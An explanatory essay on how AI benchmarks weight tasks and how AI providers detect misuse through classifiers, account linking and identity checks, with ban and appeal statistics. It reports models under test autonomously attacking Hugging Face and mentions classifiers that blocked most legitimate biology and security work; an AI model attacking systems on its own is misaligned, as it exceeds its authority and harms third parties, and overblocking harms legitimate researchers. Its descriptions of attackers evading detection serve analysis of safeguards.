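Models can rank differently depending on which questions a test includes. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labelled the questions in 54 existing tests by subject and skill, then compared 15 open-weight models on different selections of them. When the questions changed from science to art and sport, 29.5% of model pairs swapped order. The paper also assembled a test for an English-language legal chatbot. The best model on that test was not the best on a general mix of questions, though four of the top five models were the same.

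Other changes to the weights make less difference. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), the same three models stayed on top under three weighting schemes, while some lower-ranked models moved by up to five places. The schemes weighted tests by qualities such as how well they separate strong models from weak ones, so the result is only indirect evidence about weighting by share of use.

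An evaluation can match the observed share of each use and still contain unrealistic tasks. In two tests, 30% of the tasks may ask for advice, yet one test may contain tidy questions and the other long, muddled stories. Suh and Chang found that collections of conversations still differed after they had matched the mix of uses.

They also show that such differences can affect test results. They trained simulated users on seven collections of conversations and had each simulated user bring the same 100 school-level maths problems to two AI assistants, revealing each problem over several messages. One assistant solved 9.6% of the problems with one simulated user and 26.8% with another. The two assistants scored about the same with simulated users trained on WildChat, but one led by about 10 points with those trained on ShareGPT, which contains conversations people chose to share. Because the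 problems were the same, the difference came from how the simulated users asked. Both assistants were small, older models.

### GDPval, HealthBench and the Remote Labor Index

Three well-known tests set out to represent realistic use, though none takes its weights from counts of what people do with AI.

*GDPval*, which OpenAI released in September 2025, uses economic data to choose occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the occupations with the largest total wages in each, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital. Professionals from the resulting 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each taking an expert about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared models' work with humans'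 work without being told which was which.

The test is meant to represent economically valuable knowledge work, and its occupations are a defensible sample of it. But wages determine only which occupations are included. Each occupation contributes 30 tasks, so one with a huge payroll counts no more than one with a smaller payroll. The tasks are also fully specified and allow no follow-up questions, whereas a manager's request often leaves out much of what an employee needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues list this as a limitation and found that models did worse with less context.

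To build the *Remote Labor Index*, a test of AI agents on freelance work, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of their material from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold them finished projects along with the original instructions and files. The final test has 240 projects in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis, and the median project took 11.5 hours of human work. An AI agent succeeds on a project if human evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

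These jobs are highly realistic because people actually did them, nearly always for money. The projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, a narrower range than the name suggests. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, as well as work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The excluded work includes tutoring, a common use of chatbots.

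The index also reports the dollar value of completed projects, which changes the order of some agents. In the original results, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5's were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's $858. The gap in completions is about one project, too small to be a basis for choosing between the two. The change in order does show that "share of work" can mean a share of jobs or a share of money.

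HealthBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 marking criteria written by 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025). Liu and Liu found that the mix of topics doesn't reflect how common each disease is. For example, allergic reactions come up more often than diabetes. They describe the mix as "query-driven" and say that it simulates a patient's voice.

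That description is too generous. Most of the conversations are synthetic, as Liu and Liu acknowledge, and OpenAI said that it had "selected for difficulty", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Difficult conversations are useful for finding weaknesses, but their mix of topics reflects the designers' choices at least as much as patients' questions. A model that scores 60% therefore doesn't necessarily answer 60% of the public's health questions well.

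A later version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, is closer to observed use. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that OpenAI chose the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between physicians and a chatbot. The selection was stratified, drawing on set groups of cases rather than taking conversations at random, and it includes some in which physicians deliberately tried to make the model fail. Using real conversations makes the wording more authentic, but OpenAI still chose the proportions of different kinds of cases.

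### When rare uses matter most

Designers have good reason to depart from observed shares, because frequency is a poor guide to importance. Suppose 0.5% of conversations with a chatbot involve someone at risk of suicide. If the evaluation weights tasks by their share of use, a model that mishandles every one of these conversations loses at most half a percentage point from its overall score. A one-percentage-point gain in coding would offset that loss if coding makes up half of use.

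*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 consumer health questions from six public tests, including HealthBench. Less than 0.7% were about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Of the 73 questions that mentioned suicidal thoughts, 62 came from a collection of online forum posts and only nine from the newer group of tests that includes HealthBench's conversations. Developers therefore learn very little from these tests about how a chatbot handles a crisis over several messages.

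Rajkomar and colleagues also point out that only 5.5% of the questions were aimed at managing chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. This comparison is weaker, because people may take different problems to a chatbot than to a doctor, so visits to doctors are better evidence of what matters to health than of what people ask AI. For example, someone with well-controlled diabetes might see a doctor four times a year and ask a chatbot only about a new rash.

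The usual reply to the frequency objection is to weight each use by severity as well:

S = sum of (share × severity × score) ÷ sum of (share × severity)

If crisis conversations are 0.5% of use and the developer decides that each matters 100 times as much as any other conversation, they make up about a third of the overall score, so failing them would noticeably lower a model's score. But the result then depends heavily on the chosen weight, which the developer can't get from usage data. With a weight of 10, crisis conversations would make up about 5% of the score, and with a weight of 1,000, they would make up 83%.

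Severity weights also magnify errors in the counts. An imperfect classifier could easily leave the true share of crisis conversations uncertain between 0.2% and 1%. With a severity weight of 100, those conversations would make up anywhere from 17% to 50% of the score. Developers' estimates are least certain for the rare, serious uses that most need extra weight, and the low precision of classifiers makes the estimates for misuse even less certain.

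HealthBench Professional does something similar within each answer. Its criteria carry positive and negative points of different sizes, so a dangerous recommendation can lower the score more than a clumsy sentence. These points help to judge a single answer, but they don't determine how much a crisis should count relative to a request for a diet plan. Dollar values, as used in the Remote Labor Index, don't determine this either, because people don't hire freelancers for help in a suicidal crisis.

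For the most dangerous uses, a separate minimum score seems better than a weight. A developer might refuse to release any model that handles fewer than 99% of crisis conversations acceptably, however good it is at coding. Choosing 99% is still a judgment, but the threshold is easier to defend in public than a severity weight of 100, and it doesn't depend on how common crises are. The developer can then use the weighted average to compare models on everyday work, for which it is well suited.

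### Uses that nobody has tried yet

Usage data also underrepresent the tasks a model does badly, because people stop asking for them, and better classifiers can't remove this bias. If a chatbot misreads scanned invoices, accountants will try it a few times and go back to typing in the figures themselves. Invoices then almost disappear from the logs and from any test weighted by usage, so the developer has little reason to fix the problem. Tasks the model already does well attract more users, so they gain weight in the test and get more of the developer's attention.

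The gaps in observed use are large. Counts and colleagues found that almost half of consultants' work activities were absent from consulting firms' use of Microsoft's chatbot. Cai and colleagues sorted 13,275 AI applications into a detailed catalogue of activities and found that 92% fell into 6.8% of the activities. They found no applications for some kinds of work, such as authorising and assigning. Cost, habit or a company's rules may keep people from trying AI for an activity, so its absence doesn't prove that models are bad at it. Not every gap needs a test, because some of these activities are physical and others are decisions that people want to keep for themselves.

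Patwardhan and colleagues say they built GDPval from occupations partly because people can take years to adopt a technology after it becomes good enough, which makes usage data a lagging indicator. The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a test based on past use could have gone out of date. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the index's projects. At that success rate, few people would have been handing such jobs to AI, so a test weighted by usage would have barely counted them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

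Shares can shift within a few months even when nothing so dramatic happens. Between June and September 2025, information seeking lost about 5% of its share of prompts in the Microsoft data, while the share for content and communication work grew. A developer can handle such shifts by recalculating the weights every quarter, but a use with a count of zero will still get no weight. The developer has to find those uses elsewhere, such as in a catalogue of occupations or in interviews with people who tried the chatbot and gave up. Catalogues of occupations, however, leave out everything people do with a chatbot outside paid work.

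## Detecting misuse from requests, accounts and identity checks

Misuse is harder to identify than everyday use because fraudsters and spies, unlike most people, have a reason to hide why they are using a chatbot. Mistakes also matter more in misuse detection than in usage statistics, because a provider that misreads someone's purpose may block their work or close their account.

Suppose a user pastes in the code behind a hospital's login page and asks a chatbot to find a way past it. She may be a penetration tester, someone organisations pay to break into their systems and find weaknesses to fix, or she may plan to steal patient records and demand a ransom. She would type the same words and want the same answer in either case.

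### Rules that depend on facts outside the chat

Anthropic's usage policy of November 2026 forbids finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system "without authorization of the system owner". It allows the same work on systems the user owns, with the owner's permission, or within an authorised bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Whether the request about the login page breaks the rule therefore depends on the user's agreement with the hospital. Pasting the agreement into the chat would not prove that she has permission, because a criminal could paste in a forged one.

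Other bans depend on consent. Nobody may use Claude to track a person's location or communications without that person's consent, though the policy permits consumer apps whose users have opted in. A family's location-sharing app and a stalker's tracking app might have nearly identical code. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid imitating someone's face or voice without consent in ways that people could mistake for real. They also forbid tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved.

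Some bans can be enforced using only the text. For example, Anthropic doesn't allow anyone to generate sexually explicit content, which a classifier can usually recognise. The company's ban on biological weapons also applies to everyone, but it is much harder to enforce because legitimate research can involve similar work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

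### From a single request to a closed account

A provider can check the login-page request at several points, usually with more evidence each time. The quickest check is a real-time classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers during the conversation. An input classifier can use only what the user has written, while an output classifier can also use the model's answer, which may contain a working attack even if the question was vague.

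When a hospital hires a security tester, her requests to an AI system don't include the contract, so a provider may set its classifiers to react to the subject, whoever is asking. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work", so the tester will probably be blocked even though the hospital hired her. The usage policy sensibly adds that a block alone doesn't indicate a violation.

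Anthropic took this approach furthest in biology. It released its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to Opus 5, a less capable model. The launch drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. The classifier still has a deliberate safety margin, so it reroutes some requests that are very likely innocent. The 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research.

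Someone can pursue a harmful aim through requests that each look harmless, so reviewing the whole conversation later may reveal misuse that no single message did. If a user asks for a login page and then for a ransom note, the first request is no longer ambiguous. Because the review can happen after the user gets an answer, it can use a slower, more capable model. The review is possible only if the provider has kept the conversation.

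Linking accounts provides evidence that conversations alone don't contain. Anthropic's policy prohibits people from coordinating malicious activity across accounts and from returning under a new account after a ban. To enforce either rule, the company has to work out which accounts belong to the same person or group, for example by checking whether they share a payment method or send near-identical requests.

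Human investigators can check sources outside the provider's own records. They can look up who owns a web address, compare an account's activity with published reports on a hacking group, or in principle ask the hospital whether it hired anyone. This is slow, so they can examine only a small share of what the automated systems flag.

The sanction then depends on how sure the provider is. Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit her access, suspend it or end it. OpenAI has a milder option. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* says that some people Anthropic suspects of fraud may get a chance to appeal by proving their identity before they lose their accounts.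 Proof of identity can show that an account belongs to a real person, but it is weak evidence about what she was doing.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are attempts to break into systems without permission. A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 95 of them along with 9,999 innocent conversations, so its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real attempts, would be only about 0.9%.

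The provider can pass the flagged conversations to a second classifier. If this has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's, the result improves enormously:

| | True cases flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both classifiers | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The reason is easier to see with odds. Each flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is a true case:

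odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The odds start at 1 to 9,999. The first flag multiplies them by 95 and the second by 90, which brings them to about 0.86 to 1, or 46%. If a person needs ten minutes to read each flagged conversation, the second classifier reduces the work from about 1,680 hours, nearly a year for one employee, to about 31. However, the two classifiers together miss 14 or 15 of the 100 cases, while the first alone misses five.

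A single classifier would need a specificity of about 99.99%, or one false alarm per 10,000 innocent conversations, to reach a similar precision. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below that level, the provider would have to run the classifier on about 30,000 conversations known to be innocent without any false alarms.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Two classifiers that read the same text will tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging a lecture on how a famous computer virus spread. If the second classifier wrongly confirms 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 innocent conversations remain and precision is only 4%. A second stage is most useful if it draws on different evidence, such as the account's history.

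Counting flags per account removes many chance errors. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an innocent user with 50 conversations has only about a 1.4% chance of collecting three or more flags. But a penetration tester asks about breaking into systems every day, so the flags on her account aren't chance errors. If a classifier flags 95% of attackers' requests for a way past a login page and 95% of testers' requests, a flag leaves the odds that the requester is an attacker unchanged (0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1). Among people who make such requests, the flag doesn't help identify who has permission, and adding more classifiers of the same kind won't help either.

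The acceptable error rate also depends on what the provider does with flagged conversations. Sending 9,999 innocent conversations to a slightly weaker model would annoy users, but closing the accounts behind them would be indefensible. A provider can therefore reasonably use a broad classifier to reroute requests while requiring far stronger evidence for a ban.

### What revealed the purpose in known cases

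Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse, but they show what kind of evidence can establish what someone was using AI for.

In one case, an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they couldn't. Such requests alone may not indicate misuse, because red teams, which companies hire to imitate real attackers, may also need to know whether their tools escape detection. The group's targets are much harder to explain innocently. It scanned email and remote access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.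 Anthropic needed further evidence to link the group to Russia, including an operator's language and published research by others.

Another case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. The stolen records and ransom demands showed what the AI was being used for. Account details could have misled a reviewer. During the break-ins, attackers stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it against other organisations for about three weeks, so the key's registered owner was innocent. One attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had infiltrated and extorted. If so, the attacker could have shown a reviewer real proof of legitimate security work.

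Investigators used to rely partly on the technical skill shown in an attack to guess who was behind it. Anthropic no longer considers this reliable, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that recently required a skilled team. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a larger study, supports this. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

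Most of the accounts had used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 of them, or 67%, had used it to develop malicious software. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The researchers also gave each account a risk score out of 100:

- up to 35 points for the threat the person posed, including how clear the intent was;
- up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute to the harm;
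- up to 30 for actual or potential impact.

Technical skill and the number of techniques both correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). The highest-scoring attacker used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. Lateral movement was the best single marker of high risk. Accounts that used it had an average score of 56, against 47 for all accounts. Asking for malicious code is therefore a weaker sign of danger than working inside somebody's network, where there is already a victim.

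The study can't show how well any of these signals would separate attackers from innocent users, because it includes no innocent users. It found that 67% of the banned accounts developed malicious software, but it didn't measure what share of all people who ask for such software are criminals. Many may be defenders who need samples to test their products. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably favoured careless and busy users. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, but the researchers concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. A useful next step would be to score verified penetration testers the same way and see how much their scores overlap with those of the banned accounts.

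In biology, a user's purpose can remain unclear even after an investigation. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the September threat report included five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quotes the company's equally careful wording, "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Both descriptions concern what the research could lead to, which is easier to establish than what the scientists intended. The company acted despite this uncertainty, which seems reasonable when wrongly allowing such work might be catastrophic, but a researcher with good intentions could also lose access.

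Sometimes an AI system causes harm that no user intended. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by themselves (Fortune, 2026). A system that looks only for malicious users would miss such an attack. OpenAI now also monitors what GPT-6 Astra itself does whenever customers use it with tools.

### Distillation, a use spread across accounts

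Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Anthropic bans distilling its models without permission, partly because it lets a competitor copy abilities that were expensive to develop. A single exchange is almost no evidence of distillation, because someone who asks Claude to solve an algebra problem step by step may be a student or someone collecting thousands of worked solutions as training material.

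In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could exceed. A provider can see the purpose of such accounts by comparing them and finding that many send variations of the same request, aimed at the same narrow skill, and show signs of a common operator.

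Volume and similarity can mislead as well. A university that tests Claude on 50,000 exam questions would also send many similar requests from a few accounts. Its purpose may also change after the chats end. OpenAI allows people to use its models for evaluation, but its November policy also covers anyone who later supplies the outputs for training a rival model. If the university sold its results to an AI company a year later, a permitted use would become a prohibited one, but the logs would not change. OpenAI also requires prior approval for intermediaries that give others direct access to its models, which helps because such services can make thousands of customers look like one, or the reverse.

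### Evidence about the person

If the text can't show whether a tester has permission, a provider can ask about the tester. OpenAI did something similar until November 2022, when it required everyone who built on its models to register their applications. It then dropped the requirement and began to rely on automated and manual monitoring. It has since started asking questions in advance again for the most sensitive work.

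OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* calls the company's programme for security work an "identity and trust-based framework". Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise and the defensive work they want to do, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Those who prove more face fewer restrictions. In April 2026 the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with looser limits on sensitive security tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

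Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of its own:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Also proof of a professional record, such as an accreditation | Two weeks, currently longer |
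| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | Also proof of authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government | None |

If the hospital's tester works for a security firm, the firm needs Red Team Access and a separate approval for using Claude on clients' systems. If she works alone, she can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and some other activities, as well as any request with a stated malicious intent.

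Verifying users helps estimate whether a request is malicious when a classifier can't tell from the request alone. Suppose one in ten people who ask for a way past a login page is an attacker, but only one in 1,000 verified testers is. The same request is then about 100 times less likely to be malicious if it comes from a verified tester. A verified tester can also be identified and risks her career if she misuses the system. But verification doesn't establish that the owner of the system being tested has authorised a particular test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it has to rely on their promise.

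A user's profession also doesn't show what they are using the system for. The five biology cases all involved scientists, and the extortionist with the bug bounties might have had a convincing public profile. Identity checks would still have helped in that case, because someone who extorts companies is unlikely to want to prove who they are before using the system.

Stolen access is a separate weakness, because verifying an account's owner doesn't help if someone else is using the account. Defense Access members must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys. Under the seven-day rule, the key that attackers used for three weeks in the ShinyHunters case would have stopped working within a week, unless they had also stolen its replacement.

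Providers could also ask for direct evidence of authorisation. Applicants who link a cloud account to Anthropic's programme already run a command to show that they administer the account. In a similar step, the hospital could prove that it controls the login page and name its tester, and Claude would then help her attack only that page. Consent would be harder to verify this way, because a person whom somebody wants to track has no server to run a command on and may not know about the request.

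Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI limits its equivalent to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Evidence of an institution's controls is more useful than a degree certificate, because locked laboratories and a safety committee offer some protection even if one of its scientists has bad intentions.

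### Who loses access, and what they give up

Stricter checks exclude more legitimate users. A penetration testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A talented graduate who has just started a company can't meet either condition. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI would give only a handful of partners the most advanced cyber capabilities of its Astra model. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard biology safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

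Some organisations may be ineligible for reasons that have little to do with their intentions. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists considerations including an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible worries about where the capability might end up, but a hospital in a country with an intrusive government may need security testing as much as any other hospital, and its local testers could find it harder to get help.

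Verified users also give up privacy. An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that Anthropic says it uses identity-check data only to confirm identity. Users' conversations may be more sensitive than their ID. By default the programme requires data retention and human review of automated flags, and a security tester's chats may describe weaknesses that her client hasn't repaired yet, which anyone who stole the records could exploit. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control.

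In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the consultancy Forrester expects identity checks to deter hackers and make it easier to connect a user's activities, but also expects some users to leave and others to dispute whether appeals are fair. Connecting activities more easily can also threaten privacy, because a provider that can link a criminal's five accounts can also link a journalist's usual account to a separate one kept for a confidential story. OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models where it knows less about who is using them or why, according to the security site Botcrawl, so customers who insist on leaving no logs may have to accept a more cautious model.

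### Judging the answer instead of the asker

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a training method that depends less on guessing the user's intent. Earlier training had largely taught models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. This works badly for dual-use requests, because the user may get full help or none depending on how the request is worded. The newer method, which OpenAI calls "safe completions", penalises answers that break the safety rules, with heavier penalties for worse breaches, and rewards the remaining answers for being helpful.

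A model trained this way might respond to the question about the hospital's login page by explaining what kind of flaw the code contains and how to repair it, but leave out a working attack. Because it can give that answer to anyone, an attacker gains less by pretending to be a security consultant, and an honest student who phrases a question clumsily still learns something. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful on dual-use requests than its predecessor, and that its remaining mistakes were less serious. In its September 2026 overview, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at answering unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones.

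Leaving out dangerous details works best when the user doesn't need them. A parent who asks which household chemicals not to mix needs the warning but not the quantities. An authorised penetration tester may need exactly the details the model leaves out, because her client is paying her to show that the attack works. A general explanation of login security would help her little more than a refusal.

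Offering a safer version of an answer also can't help where the answer is harmless in itself. A worked algebra solution is safe whether a student reads it or a rival company trains on it. A ranked list of applicants contains nothing dangerous, though a recruiter may use it to keep older people out. When an agent scans a network, the scan is the same whether or not the network's owner agreed to it, so there may be no safer version to offer.

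OpenAI still takes the user into account. It places fewer restrictions on verified defenders and gives people it has flagged as high risk a model that refuses more. Two users can therefore ask GPT-6 Astra the same question about a login page and receive different answers because of what OpenAI knows or believes about each of them.

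## What published enforcement figures show

Outsiders can't examine the evidence behind a ban, but some providers publish how many accounts they close. Anthropic does so for each half-year on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. The series starts with the second half of 2024, for which the company reported 1.1 million bans (Anthropic, 2025). The reported total fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then rose to 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company also counts appeals and the bans it overturned.

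| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

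The percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its figures and doesn't match each appeal to the original ban. Someone banned in late December may appeal in January, for example. But rounding is far too small to explain the change in 2026. Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold in six months, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold.

### Possible reasons for the jump

Anthropic published the 11.4 million figure without explaining the increase, some of which may reflect growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives revenue figures from the company's stock market filing. They imply an average of about $8.1 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026, roughly six times the revenue of the third quarter of 2025. But revenue is a poor stand-in for the number of accounts, since one large business can spend as much as thousands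 of subscribers, and free users pay nothing.

Anthropic's stated grounds for a ban have also widened. Both of its 2025 reports mentioned only violations of its usage policy. In January 2026 it added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its Supported Region Policy, which restricts where people can use Claude. It may have started counting bans on those grounds then, or it may only have described the same count more fully. The longer list can't explain the jump by itself, because it already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025.

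Anthropic enforced some of its terms more strictly in early 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a dispute over third-party tools that connect to Claude, in which developers paying $100 to $200 a month were locked out. One user complained of being banned for building an app to track usage. If the hub's total includes bans like these, each counts the same as a ban for writing ransomware.

Distillation explains little of the increase. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or 0.2% of the bans in that half-year. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) notes that those accounts broke both the terms of service and the regional restrictions, so even a breakdown of bans by reason would need a rule for counting bans with more than one reason.

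Automated sign-ups could account for much more, since one spammer with a script can open thousands of accounts. But few spammers have much reason to appeal, so many such bans should have lowered the share of bans appealed, and that share barely changed. This is weak evidence that many of the new bans affected people who wanted their accounts back, though a spammer could automate appeals too.

### Why the totals give neither an error rate nor a prevalence

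Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 0.4% of the number it imposed. That would be the error rate if every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal. If the 11 million bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have closed about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The real number is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than spammers do, but some of them will give up or open a new account. The 42,000 figure also depends on Anthropic's review of its own decisions, and a reviewer may reject a valid appeal or give a second chance to someone who did break the rules.

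Some users may not know what to appeal against. In a forum post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer said their entire organisation had lost access and they had heard nothing back from the company. The customer wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites, which both come up in agriculture, were to blame. This is one side of one dispute, but it illustrates another problem with the count, since a single decision can close many people's accounts.

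The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%, which may mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes, but could also reflect a change in the mix of bans. Suppose 3% of appeals against misuse bans succeed, compared with 30% of appeals against location bans, because travellers can prove where they live. If location cases grew from none of the appeals to 28% of them, the overall success rate would rise from 3% to 10.6% even if neither kind of decision got worse. The rate would also rise if reviewers became more lenient, or if Anthropic reversed all the bans from one faulty detector at once.

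Estimating the prevalence of misuse would require the number of accounts, which Anthropic doesn't publish alongside its bans. The nearest figure is for the EU, where Anthropic says it averaged "well below" 45 million monthly users in the six months to October 2025. That is only an upper limit for one region, and a count of active users would leave out accounts that scripts opened but nobody used. Even the total number of accounts would not be enough, because bans include mistakes and leave out everyone who escaped detection. A rise in bans could also reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

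One published estimate does give a proportion, though of revenue rather than use. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate again combines harmful use with breaches of commercial terms. Because it is weighted by spending, an unauthorised reseller could account for millions of dollars of it, while a stalker with a $20 subscription would add almost nothing. It also covers only the customers Anthropic has identified, and the company warned that the figure may change as its monitoring improves.

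### Child-safety reports

Anthropic publishes more informative figures on child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, and it showed how it detected most of the cases:

| Detection route | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matching uploads to known images | 12,614 | 84% |
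| Classifier for previously unknown images | 2,018 | 13% |
| Other reports, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 | 1% |
| Not explained | 254 | 2% |

The first route, hash matching, compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with fingerprints of images already known to show abuse. A match is strong evidence that the user uploaded illegal material, and nobody has to guess the user's purpose. Reports from the classifier are less certain because they involve images that aren't in any database. Anthropic separates the two, so readers can see that most of the total comes from hash matching, the stronger kind of evidence, but they can't do the same for the 11.4 million bans.

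Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in late 2024, 613 in early 2025, 5,005 in late 2025 and 15,079 in early 2026. It first mentioned using classifiers as well as hash matching in late 2025. The classifiers can't be the main cause of the rise in early 2026, because hash matching alone produced 12,614 reports in that period, more than double the late 2025 total from all routes.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, and a single report may contain several images. The figures also don't measure how common abuse material is among uploads, because hash matching misses any image that isn't in the database, and Anthropic doesn't say how many new images its classifier misses.

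### From learning of a violation to suspecting one

Anthropic's enforcement standard changed on 12 November 2026. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new texts. The old policy let the company act if it learned "that you have violated" the rules, while the new one lets it act if it suspects "that you may have violated" them. The new text also adds two milder sanctions, warning users and limiting their access.

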